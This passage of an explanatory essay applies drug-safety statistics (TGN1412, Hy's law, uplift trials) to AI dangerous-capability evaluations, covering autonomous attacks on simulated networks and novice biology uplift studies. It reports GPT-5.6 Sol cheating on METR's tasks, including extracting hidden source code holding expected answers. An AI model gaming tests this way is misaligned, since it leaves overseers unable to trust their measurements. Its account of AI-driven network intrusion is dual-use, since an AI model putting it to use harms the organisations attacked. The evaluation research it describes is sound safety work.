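Doctors could be sure of the cause long before they understood the details. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that scientists took six years to work out why the animal studies had given no warning. *Living in LALA land* gives one proposed explanation, which is that CD28 differs between humans and the monkeys used in the tests. In the meantime, researchers performed a form of rechallenge that put no volunteer at risk. They exposed human white blood cells to TGN1412 fixed to a surface in the laboratory, and the cells released cytokines, according to *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* (2007).

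The trial also gives some idea of how common the reaction is, because the doctors observed everyone who received the drug. If each man has probability $p$ of reacting, all six react with probability $p^6$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p = 0.05^{1/6} = 0.61$. So, at 95% confidence, the same dose would cause the reaction in at least 61% of similar men.

### Hy's law: predicting liver failure from milder cases

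Severe liver injury is harder to attribute to a drug because it resembles other liver diseases. According to the FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), a guideline for drug developers, even a biopsy can't confirm the diagnosis. Severe injury is also rare. Most drugs withdrawn for liver damage had caused death or a transplant in no more than 1 in 10,000 patients, while developers typically test a new drug on 1,000 to 3,000 people. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a group of 3,000 patients would include no severe case.

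Researchers therefore look for a less severe injury that predicts liver failure. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes called aminotransferases into the blood, but high levels alone predict little. Tacrine, for example, can raise them in up to half of patients without causing severe injury. A more worrying sign is a build-up of bilirubin, a yellow waste product that the liver normally removes. The liver can remove much more bilirubin than it usually needs to, so levels rise only when the damage is extensive.

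Hyman Zimmerman, a liver specialist, observed that 10% to 50% of patients with this kind of drug injury and jaundice died of liver failure in the days before transplants. *Hy's law* is the informal name for the rule that came from his observation. It has three parts:

1. More patients on the drug than in the control group have aminotransferase levels at least three times the upper limit of normal.
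2. At least one of these patients also has bilirubin above twice the upper limit, without early signs of blocked bile flow.
3. Nothing else, such as viral hepatitis or another drug, explains the combination.

The FDA calls one Hy's law case "worrisome" and considers two highly predictive of severe liver injury once more people take the drug. As a rule of thumb, severe injury occurs at about a tenth of the rate of Hy's law cases. Studies in Spain and Sweden support this ratio: about 10% of patients with raised bilirubin or jaundice died or needed a transplant.

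Trials of dilevalol, a beta blocker, found two Hy's law cases in about 1,000 patients, or 1 in 500. If a tenth of such cases become severe, the rate of severe cases is 1 in 5,000, and there is an 82% chance that a group of 1,000 patients would include none. The FDA did not approve dilevalol, and a later study in Portugal, where the drug was sold, found fatal liver injury.

The predicted rate is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for two cases in 1,000 runs from about 1 in 4,100 to 1 in 140. Even if the one-tenth ratio is exact, severe injury could affect between 1 in 41,000 and 1 in 1,400 patients.

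Hy's law also depends on rates measured elsewhere. Its first part is a comparison with a control group, and the one-tenth ratio comes from following many patients with liver injuries. Two new cases are strong evidence because doctors already know how often such cases end in liver failure.

### Frequency, susceptibility and benefit

Case reports sent in by doctors and patients are usually a much poorer guide than a trial to how often a harm occurs, since many cases go unreported. Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, show how to calculate a range from them. The lower limit is the number of reports of the harm divided by the number of people who received the drug. The upper limit is the share of all reports about the drug that mention the harm. The upper limit is valid if people report that harm more readily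 than other harms, and if each treatment is followed by no more than one episode of illness on average.

They tested the method on reports of narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, after vaccination with Pandemrix, which was used in the 2009 influenza pandemic. In Finland, 688,566 people aged 4 to 19 received the vaccine. By mid-August 2010, the authorities had 177 reports about it for this age group, and one mentioned narcolepsy. The lower limit on the rate of narcolepsy is therefore 1 in 688,566, or 0.15 per 100,000, and the upper limit is 1 in 177, or 565 per 100,000, nearly 3,900 times as high.

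A study of the vaccinated population found 46 cases, or 6.7 per 100,000, which is within the range. Even this figure includes the background rate, so it is not the risk due to the vaccine alone.

A few cases also rarely show who is susceptible. Many drugs that cause liver failure do so in a small number of patients, at doses most people tolerate well. When the FDA issued its guideline, it knew of no genetic or other characteristic that reliably predicted which patients were susceptible. If doctors could identify these patients in advance, they could keep prescribing the drug to everyone else.

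Whether a regulator needs a better estimate of the rate of harm depends on what the drug is for. Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 patients. If it only shortens colds, the regulator can withdraw it at once, because even the lowest rate is too high. If it cures a cancer that would otherwise kill half the patients who take it, it is worth keeping even at the highest rate. For a drug with benefits between these extremes, the decision may depend on the true rate. Trials of tasosartan, a drug that blocks the hormone angiotensin II, produced a single Hy's law case. Regulators then asked for data on many more patients before approval, and the developer abandoned the drug.

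## Three successes in ten runs: Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack

TGN1412 injured every volunteer who received it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took over a simulated company network in only three of ten attempts, with nobody defending the network. Three successes are enough to prove that the model can do this, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often it would succeed.

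The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran the attempts on a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, taking full control of this range, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the network has around 20 machines and that the model starts without login credentials.

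Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16. No model had finished the range before Mythos Preview.

### The best run and the average run

The ten runs were uneven, which the average of 22 steps doesn't show. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each. The failed runs therefore averaged only slightly more steps than Opus 4.6 did across its runs. The average would also have been 22 if all ten runs had stopped at step 22, but Mythos Preview would never have taken over the network.

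A drug trial usually estimates an average because doctors want to know what will happen to patients in general. Testers looking for a dangerous capability care more about the best run, since an attacker can discard the attempts that failed.

A model's best result depends on how many runs it gets, so the number of runs partly determines which model is the first to finish the range. AISI gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 ten runs each at the full budget, but gave some older models only five. A model that finishes the range 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five runs and a 35% chance of failing all ten.

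Even the comparison with Opus 4.6 is weak if it uses only complete runs. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.21 for three successes in ten against none in ten. The number of steps completed is better evidence that Mythos Preview is the stronger model, because it also measures progress in the runs that failed. Opus 4.6 may be able to finish the range too, since its ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% by the exact formula behind the rule of three.

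A failed run also shows only that the model did not finish within its token budget. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial ends while most patients are still well, since some may have a heart attack the following year.

### An undefended network

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone has given it access to the network. The testers told the model to attack. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop it and lacked defensive software that real networks often have, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

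Even if a model can break into a network, few such attacks may follow. The number depends on who has access to the model, how well its safeguards work, how many people want to use it for crime and what they could already do without it. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The test did not measure propensity, meaning whether a model would attack a network without being told to.

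AISI has since tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had taken over the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded.

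This extends the existence proof to a harder network, but still one without human defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards and the range was small, with no real users and none of the outdated systems that accumulate in a working company.

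Some of these differences make a real network harder to attack and some make it easier. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Help Net Security reports that Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

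### What ten runs reveal about a rate

About a month later, AISI tested a newer *checkpoint* of Mythos Preview (a version of the model's weights saved during training). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it succeeded on The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, twice as many as the first version.

The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate, given three successes in ten runs, is 6.7% to 65.2%. There would be a 2.5% chance of three or more successes if the true rate were 6.7%, and the same chance of three or fewer if it were 65.2%. The other intervals here are calculated the same way.

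| Model | Range | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 71.5% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 73.5% to 100% |

The first two intervals overlap between 26.2% and 65.2%. Two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.37 here, which is far from significant. The newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes in ten for a significant difference at the 5% level.

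If the true success rates are 30% and 60%, testers need about 40 runs per version for 80% power, by the same calculation that gave 23,500 patients per group for rofecoxib. That is small for a drug trial, because the difference between the rates is large and success is common. But at up to 100 million tokens a run, the 80 runs for both versions could use 8 billion tokens.

A modest improvement in reliability at each step could raise the true success rate from 30% to 60%. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to complete each step 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a small gain in reliability at each step can still greatly raise the success rate over a long chain of tasks.

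The published score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also changed. The Decoder first reported that the model had solved The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported 3 of 10, but one more success in ten runs is not evidence of progress.

All these intervals describe repeated runs on the same network. They don't include the variation between networks, which matters more for estimating the risk to real companies. Running a model a thousand times on The Last Ones would narrow the interval to a few percentage points, but it wouldn't show how the model would do on other networks. For that question, each network counts as one trial, so all the runs on The Last Ones together give a sample of one.

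### When an attacker can try again

If an attacker can retry and each independent attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 66% in three attempts and 97% in ten. Even at 6.7% per attempt, the bottom of the interval, that chance is 50% in ten attempts and 95% in 44.

Retries may also be cheap. A median run on Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security. The average cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If attempts on The Last Ones cost the same, a success would cost about $560 at a rate of 30% and about $2,500 at 6.7%. Neither amount would deter a serious criminal. If each attempt cost $100,000, a success would cost about $330,000 at the higher rate and $1.5 million at the lower, and that difference could determine whether an attack was worthwhile.

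Detection can limit an attacker more than cost does. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and d the probability that the defenders detect a failed attempt and shut the attacker out for good. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, or ends the campaign with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise the attacker tries again. Because only the first two outcomes end the campaign, the chance that it ends in success is

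$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

The results for the two ends of the interval and the observed rate are:

| Success rate per attempt | 10% of failures detected | 50% detected | All detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 42% | 13% | 6.7% |
| 30% | 81% | 46% | 30% |
| 65.2% | 95% | 79% | 65.2% |

If defenders rarely notice a failure, the attacker will probably get in eventually at either of the higher rates. The success rate per attempt matters a great deal when defenders notice every failure, because the attacker then has only one chance. The Last Ones provides no estimate of d because nobody was watching for intruders.

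Detection at one company also doesn't protect the next. An attacker who tries each of ten similar companies once, with a 30% chance of getting into each, has a 97% chance of getting into at least one if the outcomes are independent. They may not be independent, because a victim may warn the others or all ten may share the same weakness.

Attempts on the same network can also affect each other. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model using progress that a different model had left behind in a target system, which saved time and money. A failed attack can therefore make the next one easier if the defenders don't fully repair the damage. In a test, researchers have to restore the simulated network after every run, or progress from earlier runs will contribute to later successes.

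### Cooling Tower: a failure that lasted a month

AISI also tested Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model's first version could not complete it. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range.

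In the second round of tests, the newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An operator of industrial equipment who was reassured by the first result could have relied on it for only about a month. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had by then rolled out the newer checkpoint to partners.

Chance could explain some of the change. Suppose the first version had also made ten attempts. It would have had a 3% chance of failing all ten if its true success rate was 30%, but a 50% chance if the rate was 6.7%. Fisher's test comparing 0 of 10 with 3 of 10 again gives p = 0.21, so these results alone are not enough to conclude that the newer checkpoint was better.

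The newer checkpoint also had different weights, and AISI attributes the stronger results to that change. It notes that a later version of the same model can be significantly more capable without a new release. If so, the April failure may have accurately reflected the first version's ability, but it would have been a mistake to assume the same of the next version.

Better elicitation could also have contributed. In its account of the second round, the institute does not say whether the scaffold or the prompts had changed. Testers could separate the two effects by running both checkpoints with both the old and the new scaffold. If the earlier checkpoint also succeeded with the new scaffold, it had the ability in April and the test did not detect it.

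Even that experiment would not separate them completely. Barnett and Thiergart count further training among the ways of bringing out an ability, so a new checkpoint may just be better at using what the previous one had already learned. The distinction hardly matters to a company facing an attack, but it does matter to anyone deciding how much to trust a test that a model failed.

The effect of elicitation is easier to isolate when the weights stay the same. In a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI normally allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved all six on every attempt, so the limit had made the same model look less reliable.

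Results can also differ because the targets do. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI later reported that the same model solved Zero Energy, which AISI also considers hardened, in all 11 completed runs. The two results don't contradict each other, since "hardened" can describe very different systems, but a reader who had taken the first as a general limit would have been wrong.

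### Why capability tests tend to err low

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this problem mathematically. They rank dangerous abilities by level, from least to most dangerous. An AI model has a true level $y_t$, which testers estimate as $\hat{y}$, the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests never detect a level above $y_t$, so the estimate can be too low but not too high.

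How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, r(y), which is the rate at which they detect danger around level y. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x is

$$P(\hat{y}\le x)=\exp\left(-\int_x^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the sensitivity between x and the true level. The estimate can be as low as x only if every test in that interval misses, which becomes less likely as the sum grows.

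If the sensitivity is constant, the probability that the estimate falls short by more than s levels is $e^{-rs}$, and the average shortfall is about 1/r. With r = 3, testers underestimate the danger by about a third of a level on average and have about a 5% chance of underestimating it by more than a full level. This is the same 3 as in the rule of three, because $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05.

Once a model has passed the hardest test, more tests of the same difficulty don't help. If the hardest test is at level 5 and the model is at level 7, the estimate is at least two levels too low, however many easier tests are added. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting investment between tests near the current estimate and tests for much more severe dangers.

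AISI has already run into this limit. Its shorter hacking tasks would take an expert up to 12 hours, and the newer Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, even when capped at 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could not tell how quickly the model's reliability would fall on longer tasks. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on that range, but they don't show how much harder a network it could handle.

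A single scale is a simplification. The first Mythos Preview could finish a 32-step attack on one range but got stuck on a seven-step attack on another, so attacks with more steps aren't always harder for a model. AISI likewise finds that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A model can therefore fail a test at one level and still have a dangerous ability at a higher level.

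Barnett and Thiergart infer a lower bound on capability from a success. That bound applies to tasks like the one tested, and attacking a defended network may be a different task.

AISI described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. This is true of what the models can do on that range, since a larger budget or a better scaffold might reveal more ability. But the results don't set a minimum success rate against a real company, because an alert security team could push the rate well below 100%.

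### When a success is false

Bova and colleagues' model assumes that a test never detects an ability an AI model lacks. If it can, taking the best result is risky because a single false success can set the estimate. Suppose 5% of runs by an incapable model produced an apparent success. Ten runs would then have a 40% chance of producing at least one, but only a 1.2% chance of producing three or more, so three successes are much harder to dismiss than one.

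That calculation works only if the false successes are independent. A flaw in the range could help every run in the same way, and repeating the runs would not correct for it.

Zero Energy had a flaw of this kind. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models had unintentionally begun "from a position of assumed compromise". The successes were real, but they are evidence of what the models can do inside a network and much weaker evidence that they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

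Leaked answers can also produce a false success. AISI has published a description of its first two ranges, so a later model might in principle see it in training and remember part of the solution. Disconnecting the range from the internet, as AISI did for Zero Energy, prevents a model from looking up answers during the run but not from using what it has already learned. Human help is easier to rule out if the log records every instruction the model received. Faulty scoring is easier to catch when success means control of a network, which another person can verify, than when a second AI model grades an essay.

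The false-positive rate, ε, accounts for all these doubts. Kaur's likelihood ratio for a reproduced success is 1/ε, which is 20 when ε is 5%.

A second, independent confirmation with the same false-positive rate would lower ε to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and raise the ratio to 400. If both confirmations rely on the same leaked answer or broken scoring program, the ratio stays at 20. Repeating a run is therefore less useful than checking it another way, such as by reading the log or rebuilding the range without the suspected flaw. Similarly, rechallenge (giving a patient the drug again) is more convincing if the patient doesn't know they are receiving it.

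Kaur puts the ratio for a failed test at about 1 when even a capable model rarely succeeds, because a model with the ability is then almost as likely to fail as one without it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or more than 270

Cheating had a large effect on a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

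METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted cheating attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
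|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though every row uses the same model and the same recorded behaviour. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not determine which row is right.

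Counting cheating as failure can make the estimate too low, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, shows how little METR could learn about long tasks from the ones that remained.

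A model that cheats by finding hidden answers in a test environment shows some skill at getting around restrictions, even though the task was supposed to measure a different ability. If the task were to break into that environment, the same actions would count as a success. In a hacking test, the testers therefore have to decide in advance which unexpected routes count as clever attacks and which exploit a fault that no real network would have.

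Cheating undermines an existence proof less than it undermines an estimated rate, because one thoroughly checked success without cheating is enough to confirm that a model can do a task. METR had to classify every attempt to estimate a time horizon, including those in which the model may have cheated without leaving an obvious trace. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating is not a fixed property of the model.

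METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. That judgement may well be right, but relying on the trend assumes that the model is not an exception to it, and the benchmark results came from the company that made the model.

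## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices: a dangerous capability tested like a drug

AISI and METR tested models that worked alone, but a common worry about biological weapons is that a model will help an untrained person do laboratory work that used to require a specialist. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that help in a randomised trial that they describe as the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory.

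### How the trial worked

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practice in the main laboratory methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

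The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked the control group from AI tools and stopped everyone from asking outsiders for help. Before random assignment, all 153 participants took a four-hour course in using AI models.

Participants attempted five tasks: pipetting accurately, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants did them as separate exercises with safe materials. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence.

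Participants knew which group they were in, since there is no placebo for a chatbot, but the staff who assessed their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code numbers and shuffled the two groups' samples together before anyone measured them. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance and finished their analysis plan before learning who had used AI.

This blinding protected two late changes from bias. The researchers replaced their planned statistical test because there were too few successes for it to be accurate. After the study, they also lowered the pass mark for virus production because the participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. If the researchers had known the results by group, they could have picked the pass mark that favoured the answer they wanted.

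The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the tested models, was one of the trial's funders. Funders commented on the design, but Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over it.

### Four successes with AI and five without

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The table's counts for the separate tasks follow from the published ratios and differences.

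| Task | AI and internet (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

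None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest is cell culture, with success rates of 68.8% and 55.3% (p = 0.059). This p-value is one-sided and tests only whether AI helped. A two-sided test, like those used for rofecoxib, would roughly double the p-value.

The 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions count as failures in the table unless they had already succeeded. Among the 128 who attended regularly, 51 of 64 in the AI group succeeded at cell culture, against 40 of 64 in the control group (p = 0.025). This apparently stronger finding is one significant result among several tasks, and the p-value is not corrected for the number of comparisons. Excluding people after random assignment can also make the groups less alike, for example if access to AI led some weaker participants to stay.

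AI may also have made the work faster. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average over the study period. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages across four tasks, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the control group. These 21 results aren't independent evidence, however, because a group that is ahead at one stage will usually be ahead at the next.

Hong and colleagues combined the evidence with a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. The model lets each task contribute to the estimates for the others and allows for differences in skill between participants. It predicts that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives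 an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they already knew that successes were scarce. It also depends heavily on the easier tasks, since pipetting and cell culture accounted for 217 of the 279 successes. A modest benefit is the best single reading of the data, but the trial gives little information about the hardest steps.

### Too few successes to detect a doubling

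The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. With about 75 people per group, those rates would have given the trial 90% power.

The researchers assumed that 53% of the control group would succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. They also assumed 58.5% for DNA assembly and 42% for virus production, but the actual figures were about 18% and 12%. Pilot tests and expert advice had made both tasks look easier than they were.

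Hong and colleagues estimate that, with so few successes, the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) was only about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. An odds ratio of 2 would mean that AI raised the success rate from the control group's 6.6% to 12.3%, and an odds ratio of 3 would mean that AI raised it to 17.4%.

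With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 12.3% with the planned power of 90%, a new trial would need about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as this trial had.

As with the heart attacks in VIGOR, the lack of significance is therefore not evidence of safety by itself, and the confidence intervals are more useful. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This interval excludes both the 21.6-point increase in the researchers' plan and the 15-point increase that specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast in a separate survey.

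The ratio is much less certain. The planned increase from 18.8% to 40.4% is a ratio of 2.15, which lies inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore suggests that AI is unlikely to add more than seven successes per hundred such novices, but it could still double their chances, because those chances were so low to begin with.

If AI had multiplied the success rate by five, to 33%, the trial would have had about a 99% chance of detecting the effect, even with the low success rates. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) give fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety, and ask for 95% power to detect it. By that standard, the trial was large enough and its result was reassuring.

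Whether fivefold is the right threshold is a judgement about risk, not a statistical question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. Someone who thinks that doubling novices' success is already dangerous would need a much larger trial.

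### Why four successes do not prove uplift

Four novices completed a difficult sequence of laboratory work with help from chatbots, and five completed it without AI. At the control group's rate, about five of the 77 people in the AI group would be expected to succeed without AI, so the four successes need no further explanation. If the researchers had tested only the AI group, they would have had an existence proof that novices with AI can do the work, and it could easily have alarmed people.

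Of the 77 beginners who had a chatbot, 53 learned to grow cells, but at the control group's rate about 43 would have succeeded anyway. Without the control group, this result could have been even more misleading, because 53 successes would sound like strong evidence of uplift. If the remaining ten reflect a real effect, no one can tell which ten people the chatbot helped, just as doctors could not tell which heart attacks in APPROVe were due to rofecoxib.

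The chat logs can't settle this, because they don't show whether a participant would have found the same advice elsewhere. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

Vaccaro and colleagues build the comparison into their measure of uplift:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

A value of 1 means no uplift. If people without AI cannot do the task, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. A single success with AI would then be enough to show that AI can provide the capability, just as one kidney stone made of the drug itself shows that the drug can cause stones.

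But a control group with no successes does not prove that the true rate is zero. If none of the 76 people in the control group had completed the core sequence, four successes in the AI group would have made U infinite. Fisher's exact test would still have given p = 0.06, because luck alone could have put all four successes in the AI group. By the rule of three, the true rate without AI could have been as high as 4%, enough to expect three successes among 77 people. Doctors knew the background rate for TGN1412 from long experience, but nobody had similar experience with how often untrained people succeed at these tasks.

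The ratio is also unstable when successes are rare. If three of the five successful people in the control group had failed, U would have risen from 0.79 to nearly 2. In cell culture, where more than half of the control group succeeded, U could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio partly because it allows comparisons between tasks, but a ratio of 1.8 would mean a success rate of 100% in cell culture and only 12% in the core sequence. Reports should therefore always give both groups' success rates alongside the ratio.

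### Larger effects in written tests

Other trials have found more uplift, mostly in work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four question sets that had expert results.

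The study had few participants. Ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between working with and without AI, and 47 others did longer programming tasks. Switching helps because each person's results with AI can be compared with their own results without it. But hundreds of answers from ten people are still evidence about only those ten, much as many runs on The Last Ones are evidence about only one network. A few participants also found some of the exact questions posted online.

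The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one virology troubleshooting test, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. Some of the gap between the novices and the models may be because the latest models were better than those the novices used. Even so, it suggests that many novices asked the wrong questions, ignored good answers or talked themselves out of correct ones.

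In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights reported a much larger trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training to write hypothetical attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had an unreleased AI model from the start, another had only the internet, and the third wrote a plan with the internet and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

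Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it appeared in two comparisons. One compared new plans written with and without the model, and the other compared the third group's plans before and after revision. In each, scores had to improve by at least 10% of the grading scale, and the improvement had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The developer then added safeguards, and a repeat test found no material uplift.

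Gupta and colleagues write that red teaming can provide existence proofs of dangerous capabilities but can't show whether a model systematically helps a population of non-experts. In their own study, experts rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's or better in 19% to 69% of the plans, depending on the type of weapon, but in three of the four areas the plans made with AI did not meet the standard for material uplift.

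That standard makes false alarms unlikely but misses more real effects. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the opposite priority, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, and they warn that a Bonferroni correction can hide real risks. The revision comparison also had no control group revising plans without the model, so any improvement may partly reflect a second day of work. Since nobody carried out the plans, even the positive result depends on experts' guesses about what would have worked.

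The AI company Reflection described a smaller written trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either the company's new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. The two groups' results did not differ significantly, and one participant's result was far from the rest. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't support that conclusion. Comparing two models may show which one helps more, but not whether either helps more than a search engine, and a trial this small could miss a large difference. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

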